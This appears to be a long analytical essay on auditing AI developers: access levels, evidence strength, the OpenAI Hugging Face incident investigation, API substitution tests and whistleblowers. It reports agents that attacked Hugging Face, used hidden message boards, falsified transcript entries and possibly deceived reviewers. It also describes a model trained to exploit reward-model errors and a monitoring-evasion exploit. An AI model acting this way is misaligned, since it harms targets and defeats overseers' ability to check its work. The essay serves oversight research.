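An auditor that draws its own sample doesn't have to rely on the developer's choice of records, but the sample won't help if those records can't answer the question. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a developer ran a promised safety test in March, and the developer offers full access to the model's weights. Running a test doesn't change the weights, so the auditor can't learn from them whether it took place. A few lines from the log of the computers that run the tests might quickly settle the matter.

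### When more looking doesn't help

Write a for the access an auditor has and o for anything it might see with that access. If, for two hypotheses H₁ and H₂,

P(o | H₁, a) = P(o | H₂, a) for every possible o

then the likelihood ratio is 1 whatever turns up, and the odds between H₁ and H₂ never move. Cleverer analysis doesn't help, because its output depends only on o. The auditor needs a different a. An auditor who sees a developer's deployments but never its tests is in this position.

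More often the two distributions differ slightly, and the auditor can make up for poor access by collecting more observations. Suppose the developer in the release-test example gives its word instead of showing logs. A careful developer always tells the truth, while a lax one that has skipped a test claims half the time to have run it. A careful developer will then say it ran the test 95% of the time, and a lax one 80% of the time. One such assurance lowers the auditor's probability that the developer is lax from 20% to 17.4%, where a clear log would lower it to 13.6%. Getting below 5% takes four clear logs or ten assurances, and ten assurances from the same compliance office are hardly independent.

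Before requesting access, the auditor can work out which explanations each request would distinguish. The table gives illustrative chances of seeing each sign under each of the three explanations for a missing test record.

| Sign | Skipped | Misfiled | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same folder, searched again, is still empty | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The computing logs show a test job on that date | 2% | 95% | 95% |
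| The document system shows that someone opened the record after the auditor asked for it | 0% | 5% | 90% |

Searching the folder again would not help. Suppose the auditor initially assigns a probability of 40% to "skipped", 40% to "misfiled" and 20% to "withheld". If the computing logs contain no test job, the probability of "skipped" rises to 93%. If they do contain one, it falls to about 1%, but "misfiled" is still twice as probable as "withheld", because the logs would look the same in both cases. To distinguish those two, the auditor needs the document system's history. If someone opened the record after the request, the probability of "withheld" rises to 90%, and if nobody did, "misfiled" rises to 93%.

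For each disputed claim, the auditor should request access to whichever record, system or person would be different if the claim were false.

| Disputed claim | What would differ if it were false | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Staff used the model only after its safety test | the order of two dates | test job logs and the first use by a staff account |
| The company reported an incident within 15 days of discovering it | the date of the first internal mention | incident tickets, internal messages, the engineer on duty |
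| The published results are all the results | the number of runs | the full list of runs, including those stopped early |
| Monitoring was on all year | a gap in the settings history | the monitoring system's change log |
| Managers didn't overrule the safety team | what the team advised and remembers | draft advice, and interviews without a manager present |

The auditor also has to ask who can edit each record. If the developer can rewrite a log, it can look the same whether they ran a test or skipped it and forged the entry. A cloud company's invoice for the computing time is better evidence, because the developer would need someone else's help to alter it.

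### Kinds and levels of access

Most writing on access for AI auditors is about access to the model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) set out the usual terms in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

- Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs to a model and read its outputs.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the probabilities the model gave to each possible next word.
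- White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights, its activations (the numbers it computes as it works) and the ability to train it further.
- Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as its code, documentation, training data and internal test results.

Nearly every request in the table of disputed claims is for outside-the-box access. For questions about a developer's conduct, a spreadsheet of dates may be more useful than white-box access, which is sometimes treated as the highest level on a single scale.

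The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits the companies that sign it to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not define the term. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) proposed three access levels to define it, each matching one of the standards the code mentions.

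| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in the code | "best practice" | "the state of the art" | "more innovative" |
| Model | black-box, including versions without safety training and the model's written reasoning | grey-box, including further training on the evaluator's own data | white-box |
| Internal tests | the developer's assertions about them | a detailed description of the methods | full reports and transcripts |
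| Time | at least 20 business days | at least 20 business days | more than 20 business days |
| Might suit | minor updates and low-risk models | large jumps in capability | decisions to release that depend on the result |

Charnock and colleagues think companies could clearly provide AL2 today. They based the levels on public information about what evaluators have received, so they may have misjudged current practice. They also found that real evaluations often fell short on time. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

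The levels are meant for evaluating dangerous capabilities, so an auditor of conduct has to read them differently. The row on internal tests, not the row on the model, is relevant to whether a test took place. In that row, the auditor has only the developer's word at AL1, which is the ten-assurances case, and has transcripts at AL3. None of the levels includes internal messages or interviews with staff, so even AL3 might not show when a company discovered an incident. An auditor could reasonably ask for AL1 access to the model and AL3 access to the test records.

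### A game with a planted secret

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment on whether access makes a difference, a blind auditing game. The organisers, most of them at Anthropic, trained a language model to have a hidden objective. They first taught it about supposed errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. One supposed error was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. The model also exploited errors that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

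Four teams who didn't know about the hidden objective then investigated the model for worrying behaviour and its causes. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used several methods, including searching the training data, provoking the model into odd behaviour and interpretability, which is the study of a model's internal workings. The fourth team could only query the model and didn't find the objective.

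This fits the principle but is weak evidence by itself. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was still a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. That team also lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure doesn't show which mattered more.

The auditing game gives only indirect evidence about developers' conduct. The secret was in the model, and the people who put it there wanted the game to be winnable. They gave three teams the complete, genuine training data, and nobody at the company was trying to mislead anyone. A developer with something to hide might remove the revealing documents first. The game supports a narrower conclusion, that auditors with access to complete and genuine training data can find out things about a model that its outputs may not reveal.

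### Six days at OpenAI

Outsiders got a much closer look at a real developer after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They described the work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

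OpenAI defined the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, but virtually all the data the investigators reviewed was from 7 July or later, so in practice they examined one week. On 29 July, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had earlier proposed for such investigations. They covered which models took part, their instructions, actions and reasoning, and whether they hid their actions or worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the hacking test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour.

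The agreement left out whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. It also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. These last three exclusions cover most of what an auditor of the company's conduct would want to know.

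The visit was meant to last two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice to fill gaps in the data, for a total of six days. According to a New York Times story in The Indian Express, they could study the logs only on the premises and stayed until ten at night. Cotra told the newspaper that their view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days and that they understood some of the main points, such as how the agents had organised themselves, only on the last day. If the visit had ended after two days, they would have published a different account.

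By the end, the auditors had about 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including their raw reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset.

At first OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. From those alone, an auditor can't tell how many agents behaved otherwise. For the last visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, some of them repeats, selected with a simple search for any contact with the message board. To test whether the set was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.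 This is a good check for any auditor to copy, because if 3% or more of all the items have no match, there is less than a 5% chance that all 100 in a random sample will have one. But both the messages and the transcripts came from OpenAI, so the check couldn't reveal anything missing from both.

Wijk and colleagues report that they couldn't query the unreleased model that made up about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't access it either. Most transcripts were missing a little activity. More than 7% contained entries that the agents had falsified as experiments, and the investigators couldn't rule out subtler falsification. Six days was far too short to read such long transcripts, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. Those agents made errors, some of which the investigators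 missed for a while, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. The investigators also couldn't rule out that these agents had deliberately deceived them. Charnock and colleagues had warned that information loses its value when an evaluator has no time to use it.

The one-week scope couldn't settle whether OpenAI had a single bad week or its agents had been doing similar things unnoticed for months, because the week's logs would look much the same either way. OpenAI itself supplied the answer when it said at a security conference that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, told the New York Times that the investigation had covered "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure mattered more for judging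 whether the company was fixing the problem.

OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers in and supported the publication of their report. It said the collaboration set an important precedent and that it would use what it learned to better support future investigations. It also published its own account of the whole two months. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers helped validate its key findings. METR and Redwood didn't see that account before publication, and checking it was outside their brief.

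### Who controls the published version

The same principle applies to an audit's readers, who depend on what the auditor may publish. If the developer can remove unfavourable findings without a trace, readers can't tell from a favourable report whether there were any. OpenAI has handled this in different ways across its recent engagements with outsiders.

| Engagement in 2026 | What outsiders could examine | What they could publish |
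|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | the model, its raw reasoning, answers to a questionnaire | a post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve |
| METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring, July and August | internal code, documents and some technical staff | a broad summary, with no right to disclose OpenAI's redactions |
| METR and Redwood's Hugging Face investigation, July and August | transcripts, messages and nine researchers | a full report, with a statement of whether redactions mattered |
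| Apollo Research's assessment, from November | selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | two reports, with an explanation of how redactions affect the conclusions |

METR (2026) was honest in disclosing the approval condition at the top of its June evaluation, but a reader still can't tell what an unapproved version would have contained. The monitoring review seems to have gone deepest into OpenAI's internal systems. Reuters reported in The Straits Times (*External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*) that the review found, among other things, an exploit that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions out of the monitoring. The public got only a summary of the 61-page report OpenAI received. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this.

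In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. Such a statement reveals no secrets, and readers would learn something if a later report omitted it.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, after Anthropic announced a similar plan, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's November agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire gave them less access than that. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than it had proposed. Apollo will spend four months studying whether models could covertly work against their developer's intentions and whether the safeguards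 would detect this. Transluce has about six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will use interpretability tools to monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI has a say over the people involved as well as the documents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluators' teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list gets in touch, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Nobody outside the company has access to its internal messages on Slack, which are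 probably the best record for questions such as when it first knew of an incident.

OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for evaluations of this kind, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Those are fair points about a pilot, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out a more basic limitation in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The closest is a second assessment by Transluce, planned to start in early 2027, which would cover how test results inform decisions to release a model.

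Apollo's terms with OpenAI bar it from publishing what employees say in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. An auditor can treat a refusal like any other silence and ask how often an honest company would have refused.

Interviews are also less useful if staff don't feel free to talk. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he says that OpenAI cited his communication with METR as the reason, without giving details, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says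 the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right.

An auditor can see the effect on its interviews without settling the question. Suppose five employees know of a skipped test, and each has a 50% chance of mentioning it to an auditor, independently of the others. The chance that all five keep quiet is about 3%, so five uneventful interviews are strong evidence that nothing happened. If fear of dismissal lowers each employee's chance of mentioning it to 20%, the chance that all five keep quiet rises to 33%, and the same interviews are much weaker evidence. The three researchers said in the letter they published after leaving that they feared this kind of chilling effect.

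### Who can insist on access

All of OpenAI's arrangements rest on contracts that the company chose to sign. It can decline to sign the next one, and its contract with Apollo lets it withhold information on grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 doesn't change this. It sets no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the outside auditors, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026), and it doesn't require companies to publish the results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. OpenAI has nonetheless presented its November agreements as supporting its commitments under the accord.

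The European code goes further for its signatories by setting expectations in advance, including the 20 business days. From 2028, Illinois will require yearly audits of compliance with the law. Compliance is a question of conduct, so auditors there will need access to dates, logs and staff more than to the model. A public authority can also use a subpoena, as California did with OpenAI. Even with a legal right to records, an auditor has to know which ones to ask for.

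### What access costs

Developers have reason to worry about their secrets. An evaluator with grey-box access can use the probabilities a model gives to its next words to work out details of the model's design, and people who evaluate several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, answers that outsiders already inspect nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

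Access also gives attackers another way in. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study that Google supported, lists seven risks, including theft of the model, stolen passwords and access that outlasts the evaluation. The evaluator METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to its account for using public AI models in March, and that others probed its systems in May but failed to reach internal data. Testing can also go wrong without an attacker. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of tests at two outside partners.

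Charnock and colleagues, like Hurel and colleagues, propose largely standard protections. Evaluators can work on site or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. Their accounts can expire automatically and give access only to what the task requires, and a log can record every file they open. Both groups think such measures make deeper access workable, though they rely mainly on expert judgement and practice in other industries.

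Some of these protections weaken the audit. In the monitoring review, the evaluators had escorts and used OpenAI's own devices. A developer that can see which files an auditor opens can guess what the auditor suspects. A third party could instead hold the access log and release it only if a leak occurred. Auditors can also limit disclosure by asking only for the records that would settle the question, because a list of test runs with dates reveals far less than a set of weights.

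Safeguards work least well against capture, in which an auditor goes easy on a company because it needs something from it. METR and Redwood took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, but they used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models and could do the work only by invitation. They acknowledge in their report that such work depends on strong relationships with companies. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. None of this shows that anyone softened a finding, and the Hugging Face report is blunt in places. But an evaluator that fears it won't be invited back may ask for less, and readers can't see which requests it chose not to make.

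Rules agreed before the work begins reduce the pressure. Apollo's terms, for example, don't let OpenAI seek a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. An auditor can also publish its requests with the developer's answer to each, so that readers can see which disputed claims the auditor had the means to settle. These measures don't stop a developer from choosing a more agreeable auditor next time. Preventing that would take a law that lets somebody else choose the auditor, or at least stops a developer from dropping an auditor over its findings.

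## Using evidence the developer does not hand over

An auditor can query a developer's public products, study records of chip sales or listen to a former employee without a contract. The developer doesn't choose this evidence, but most of it is indirect and could have an innocent cause. Its strength therefore depends on how probable it would be if the developer had not done what the auditor suspects, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Outsiders have measured that probability well in some cases and can't measure it at all in others.

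### Whether a service runs the model it advertises

Many companies sell access to AI models through an API, which takes a customer's text and returns the model's answer. The customer can't see which model produced the answer, so a company can save money by using a cheaper model or a compressed copy of the one it advertised.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this suspicion into a statistical test. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so an auditor can run the genuine model and compare its answers with the service's. The test sends about 25 prompts to both, around ten times each, and scores two answers to the same prompt by the number of positions at which they match. The distance between the genuine model and the service is then

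distance = (average match within the genuine answers) + (average match within the service's answers) − 2 × (average match between the two)

The auditor repeatedly compares two batches from the genuine model to learn how large a distance chance alone produces. In simulations with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test's median probability of catching an altered model was 77.4%. At those rates, a flag is about 15 times as likely when the model has been altered as when it is genuine.

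Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies in summer 2024, with the false-alarm rate set at 1%, and flagged 11. If all 31 had run Meta's weights faithfully, the expected number of flags would have been about 0.3. Chance can't explain the result, but a flag could result from compression or a faulty setting as well as a deliberate swap. Liang, a member of the team, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. He disclosed this, and the team shared no results with any provider before publication.

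Honest services also differ in how random they make their answers, how they penalise repetition and what hidden instructions they add, and they usually don't tell customers about these choices. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that allows for these differences. The test measures how improbable each answer is under the genuine model, adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch, and counts the answers that remain very improbable. It flags a service only if the count exceeds what the least favourable honest configuration would normally produce.

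The researchers tried the method on 26 services that they classed as honest from documentation and a short check. The table shows the results for 200 requests when a service secretly answers 10% of them with another model. The false-alarm rate is the highest for any honest service in the group, and the likelihood ratios are calculated from the detection and false-alarm rates.

| Genuine model and settings | False alarms | Substitution caught | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
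|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, fixed settings | 3.5% | 33% | 9 | 0.69 |
| Qwen, service's own settings | 0.2% | 69% | about 350 | 0.31 |
| Gemma, fixed settings | 0.3% | 89% | about 300 | 0.11 |
| Gemma, service's own settings | 6.9% | 100% | 14 | close to 0 |

A pass also does not rule out substitution. When the substitute was the previous Qwen release, served from its developer's own platform with default settings, the test never detected a 10% substitution. Two older methods, including a version of Gao and colleagues' method, detected no 10% substitution in the fixed-settings trials once the researchers calibrated them to the same range of honest settings.

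An auditor therefore has to check what a published error rate covers. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) defines a false positive as a flag on a service that runs the claimed model in one reference configuration, so its false positive rate does not cover honest services with other settings. *AgentProv* (2026) argues that tests based on text can falsely accuse an honest provider, and instead compares which software tools a model chooses to use. Its test rejected all 630 pairs of mismatched models, but the likelihood ratio also depends on how often the test rejects honest providers. A pass is also weaker evidence if the provider can recognise the test. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could spot unusual queries and send only those to the genuine model.

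Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, draw limited conclusions from such tests. They examined resellers that offer unofficial access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, and found 17 such services in use across 187 academic papers. Of the 24 endpoints they tested (each one model at one reseller), 11 failed an identity check. They treat a difference in behaviour as showing only that the endpoint doesn't reproduce the official one. They report evidence of substitution only if the answers match a specific other model, and even then they say that the match supports substitution without proving it or showing what the operator intended. A pass applies only to the period of the test.

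### Private testing before a release

Outsiders have also inferred what companies did before releasing a model. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, which produces a public ranking. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, suspected that some companies were testing many unreleased versions there and publishing only the best. Between January and March 2025 they collected 5,864 comparisons, and in most of them they asked the models to identify themselves. They attributed 64 unreleased models to ten providers and could not attribute another 14. Meta had 27 unreleased models on the main ranking shortly before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on the ranking for models that handle images.

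A model's answer about who made it can be wrong. Anyone can build on Llama's published weights, and the resulting model might still name Meta as its developer. Some of the anonymous models named OpenAI or Google, but Singh and colleagues attributed them to Arena, the organisation that runs the ranking, which was running them for a research project. The number of answers per model also varied, from 73 for one Meta version to one for another. Still, 27 misattributions just before Llama 4 would be a remarkable coincidence. Arena's reply listed several claims that it considered wrong, but this count wasn't among them.

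How much this testing raised scores is less certain. If scores vary by chance, the highest of several is on average higher than a single one, even when the models are identical. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error overlap, as Arena objected, but a company can still gain from a chance difference by keeping the higher score. With margins of about 21 points either way and independent errors, the expected gain is about 6 points with two identical copies and 22 points with 27 copies.

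Arena estimates the gain from testing multiple versions at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive. The simulation by Singh and colleagues gave much larger gains, although they describe it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and 50 points from 20 in another. Arena replied that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. When the versions differ in quality, part of the gain comes from choosing a better model, which Arena regards as a benefit of testing.

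The organisers also said that they publish only the score of the model a company releases. Willison (2025) replied in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that this misses the main point, because the company can choose which version to release after seeing the scores. He wanted each top score to come with the number of versions tested and their results. Arena promised a smaller change. If a company tests more than ten versions in parallel, Arena will mark the released model's score "provisional" until the model has 2,000 new votes.

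The claim of favouritism has weaker support. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs, and inferred that only some organisations knew they could test this way. But academic labs may release few models, so they might well have tested none in three months even if they all knew. Arena says its policy has been public since March 2024 and that any provider can submit versions, subject to capacity. Live Science's *AI benchmarking platform is helping top companies rig their model performances* quotes the organisers as saying that if one provider chooses to submit more tests than another, this does not mean the other is treated unfairly. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the ranking, and they disclosed this.

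An outsider who doesn't know how many versions a company tested can still calculate how many it could have tested before a published lead became statistically unreliable. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, do this under different assumptions about how alike the versions are. Similar versions tend to make the same mistakes, so testing more of them inflates the best score less than testing independent ones would. In their examples, 27 related versions inflate it as much as 5 to 19 independent ones. A lead might therefore remain reliable with 17 hidden versions if the correlation between every two is at least 0.56, but not with 27. On another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, they examined 394 cases of one model placed just above another and found that in 391 the lead was too small to be statistically reliable even if the company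 had tested only one version.

### Whether a developer trained on particular data

Writers and publishers suing AI companies often want to prove that a developer trained a model on their work. One method, membership inference, looks for signs that a text was in the training data, such as the model predicting it unusually well. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that this method can't provide convincing proof. The copyright owner has to show that the test would rarely give a positive result if the developer hadn't used the text. Measuring that requires versions of the model trained without the text, but outsiders don't know exactly what is in the training set, and retraining a large model is too expensive.

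The missing false-positive rate matters a great deal. Suppose the test gives a positive result for 80% of texts in the training data, and the owner starts with a 20% belief that the developer used theirs. If the false-positive rate is 1%, a positive result raises that belief to 95%. If it is 40%, the belief rises only to 33%. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem because Meta had published the genuine model, so they could see how the unaltered model behaves.

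High false-positive rates are a realistic concern with membership inference tests. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the tests often wrongly flag close neighbours of a training example as training data. They describe a scenario in which an outside investigator uses such a test to accuse a company in court, and the company discredits the investigator by showing how often the test is wrong on similar data. A test may also wrongly flag a novel if the model was trained on many reviews of it but not on the novel itself.

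Zhang, Das and colleagues propose three sounder kinds of proof. The first uses canaries, which are random strings that the owner plants in the data before publishing it. Suppose the owner generates 1,000 such strings, picks one at random and publishes only that one. If the developer never used the data, the published string has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking as the most familiar to the model. The owner knows this rate without retraining anything. The second, watermarked data, works similarly because the owner adds a pattern that should be absent from a model trained without the data. The third is data extraction, or getting the model to reproduce the text itself, since a long, distinctive passage is very unlikely to appear by chance.

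Even these methods show only that the text reached the training data. The developer may have collected it from someone else's copy without knowing whose it was. Canaries also have to be in place before training starts. An auditor can check a promise not to train on customers' conversations by planting random strings in its own test accounts and later looking for traces of them in new models.

### Counting chips and finding data centres

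Training a large model takes many specialised chips, which leave sales records, occupy buildings and use electricity. Outsiders can therefore try to estimate the most computing a company or country could be running without declaring it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify AI agreements, uses estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some small known companies and some unknown.

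The calculation subtracts what outsiders can account for from the total, so the result depends on what counts as accounted for. The table treats each chip as equal to one H100, a common Nvidia chip, and compares the remainder with a 10,000-chip cluster, which draws about 10 megawatts.

| What outsiders know | Chips left over | Clusters of 10,000 those chips could fill |
|---|---|---|
| the facilities that house 15% of the chips | 17.2 million | about 1,700 |
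| the owners of 15.7 million chips | 4.5 million | 450 |
| the owners after further tracing, as Koopmanschap and Barten expect | about 1 million | about 100 |

The third row is their rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. If the estimated total of 20.2 million chips is 5% too low, the calculation leaves out another million, as many as the bound itself. Epoch AI searched only for large facilities, so the first row overstates how much is unknown. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't show where they are or what they are used for.

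Small buyers leave few public records, so a large number of unaccounted-for chips is almost as probable if nobody is hiding a cluster as if somebody is. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, which makes the leftover chips very weak evidence of a hidden cluster. Their number can rule out only projects that would need more chips than remain.

Satellite images can confirm where a large facility is, mainly from its cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A 10-megawatt data centre fits in about 2,000 square metres and usually needs several towers or a large cooling plant. If such a data centre is sure to have a row of towers, it is at least 30 times as likely to have one as an ordinary small building is. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed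 all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their figure for what satellites can find rests on this single analysis.

Electricity records are more ambiguous. A large data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, so an auditor can use a steady load to decide where to look, but not to determine who is using the chips or for what.

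An auditor can learn more about a particular developer from chip counts by starting with that developer's own chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the problem of unknown data centres from the problem of undeclared work in known ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) addresses undeclared work with compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of its work and inspectors check that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. A developer with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If checks confirm 95% of them, the remaining 10.8 million are equal to 5,000 chips running the whole time. That rules out an undeclared training run that needs 30 million chip-hours, but it can't show whether the developer skipped a safety test, which would use far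 less.

### What an insider's report is worth

A person who was present can describe conduct that left no other trace. Scher and Thiergart note that whistleblower programmes and interviews have strong precedents and can test claims about models, development practices and chip production. The best-known whistleblower programme is run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that the SEC gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in sanctions, allows them to remain anonymous and protects them from retaliation. The SEC has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

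In the release-test example, there was a 12% chance that the developer had skipped a given test. Suppose ten employees would know if it had, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is then 40%. Suppose also that if the developer ran the test, there is a 2% chance that someone reports it as skipped, by mistake or out of spite. A report then has a likelihood ratio of 20.

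| | Chance of a report if skipped | Chance of a report if run | Belief in "skipped" after a report | Belief in "skipped" after no report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak legal protection | 40% | 2% | 73% | 7.7% |
| Strong legal protection | 80% | 4% | 73% | 2.7% |

The second row assumes that protection raises each employee's chance of speaking to 15% and doubles the chance of a false report. A report then provides evidence as strong as before, but the absence of one is much stronger evidence that the developer ran the test. A reward can also make reports more reliable. The SEC pays whistleblowers only from sanctions it collects, so an unfounded accusation earns nothing.

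The absence of a whistleblower report is weak evidence if few people knew about the violation. With three employees instead of ten, and weak protection for whistleblowers, the absence of a report would lower the belief that a test was skipped only from 12% to 10.7%. Baker and colleagues similarly list as a weakness of whistleblower programmes that their effectiveness depends on how many people took part in a violation and how loyal they are.

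To judge a report's credibility, an auditor should ask how the person knows. A first-hand account of an empty test queue is better evidence than a second-hand one. Details such as a date or a project name also help, because the auditor can check them elsewhere. But correct details mostly show that the person had access. For example, an engineer may describe the computer system accurately but wrongly claim that nobody ran a test that another team ran. Leakers also choose which documents to show, just as developers do.

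Inspectors can also ask questions instead of waiting for a report. Scher cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors interview staff at the facilities they visit. He also discusses lie detectors, whose reliability as a screening tool scientists haven't established, and suggests that even a weak signal could justify looking further. A signal with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would raise the estimated probability that a test was skipped from 12% to 17%. That might justify asking for the computing logs, but it wouldn't support a finding.

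### Several traces from one source

Public evidence, like test records signed by one manager, often isn't independent, so the auditor can't simply multiply the likelihood ratios. Suppose a newspaper reports that an insider says the developer skipped a test, and then a second newspaper reports the same. The second may have found its own insider, or it may be relying on the first one. Let c be the chance that it is relying on the same person. If an independent insider would come forward with probability 40% after a skipped test and 2% after a completed one, the likelihood ratio of the second report is

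(c + (1 − c) × 0.40) / (c + (1 − c) × 0.02)

| Chance that both reports have the same source | Likelihood ratio of the second report | Belief in "skipped" after both |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 98% |
| 10% | 3.9 | 91% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 79% |
| 100% | 1 | 73% |

Even a 10% chance of a shared source removes most of the second report's value. The auditor should therefore trace every item to its source, give each group of items with a common source a single likelihood ratio, and multiply these ratios across groups. If the auditor can't tell whether two items share a source, it can use a formula like this one and report the result for several values of c.

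Sources can overlap in ways that are not obvious. The chip-ownership count and the list of data centres both come from Epoch AI and rely partly on company documents, so the same misstatement could affect both. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues combined their identity check with the test by Gao and colleagues. The two tests analyse answers differently, but an honest service with unusual settings might fail both, so multiplying their likelihood ratios overstates the evidence when both tests flag a service.

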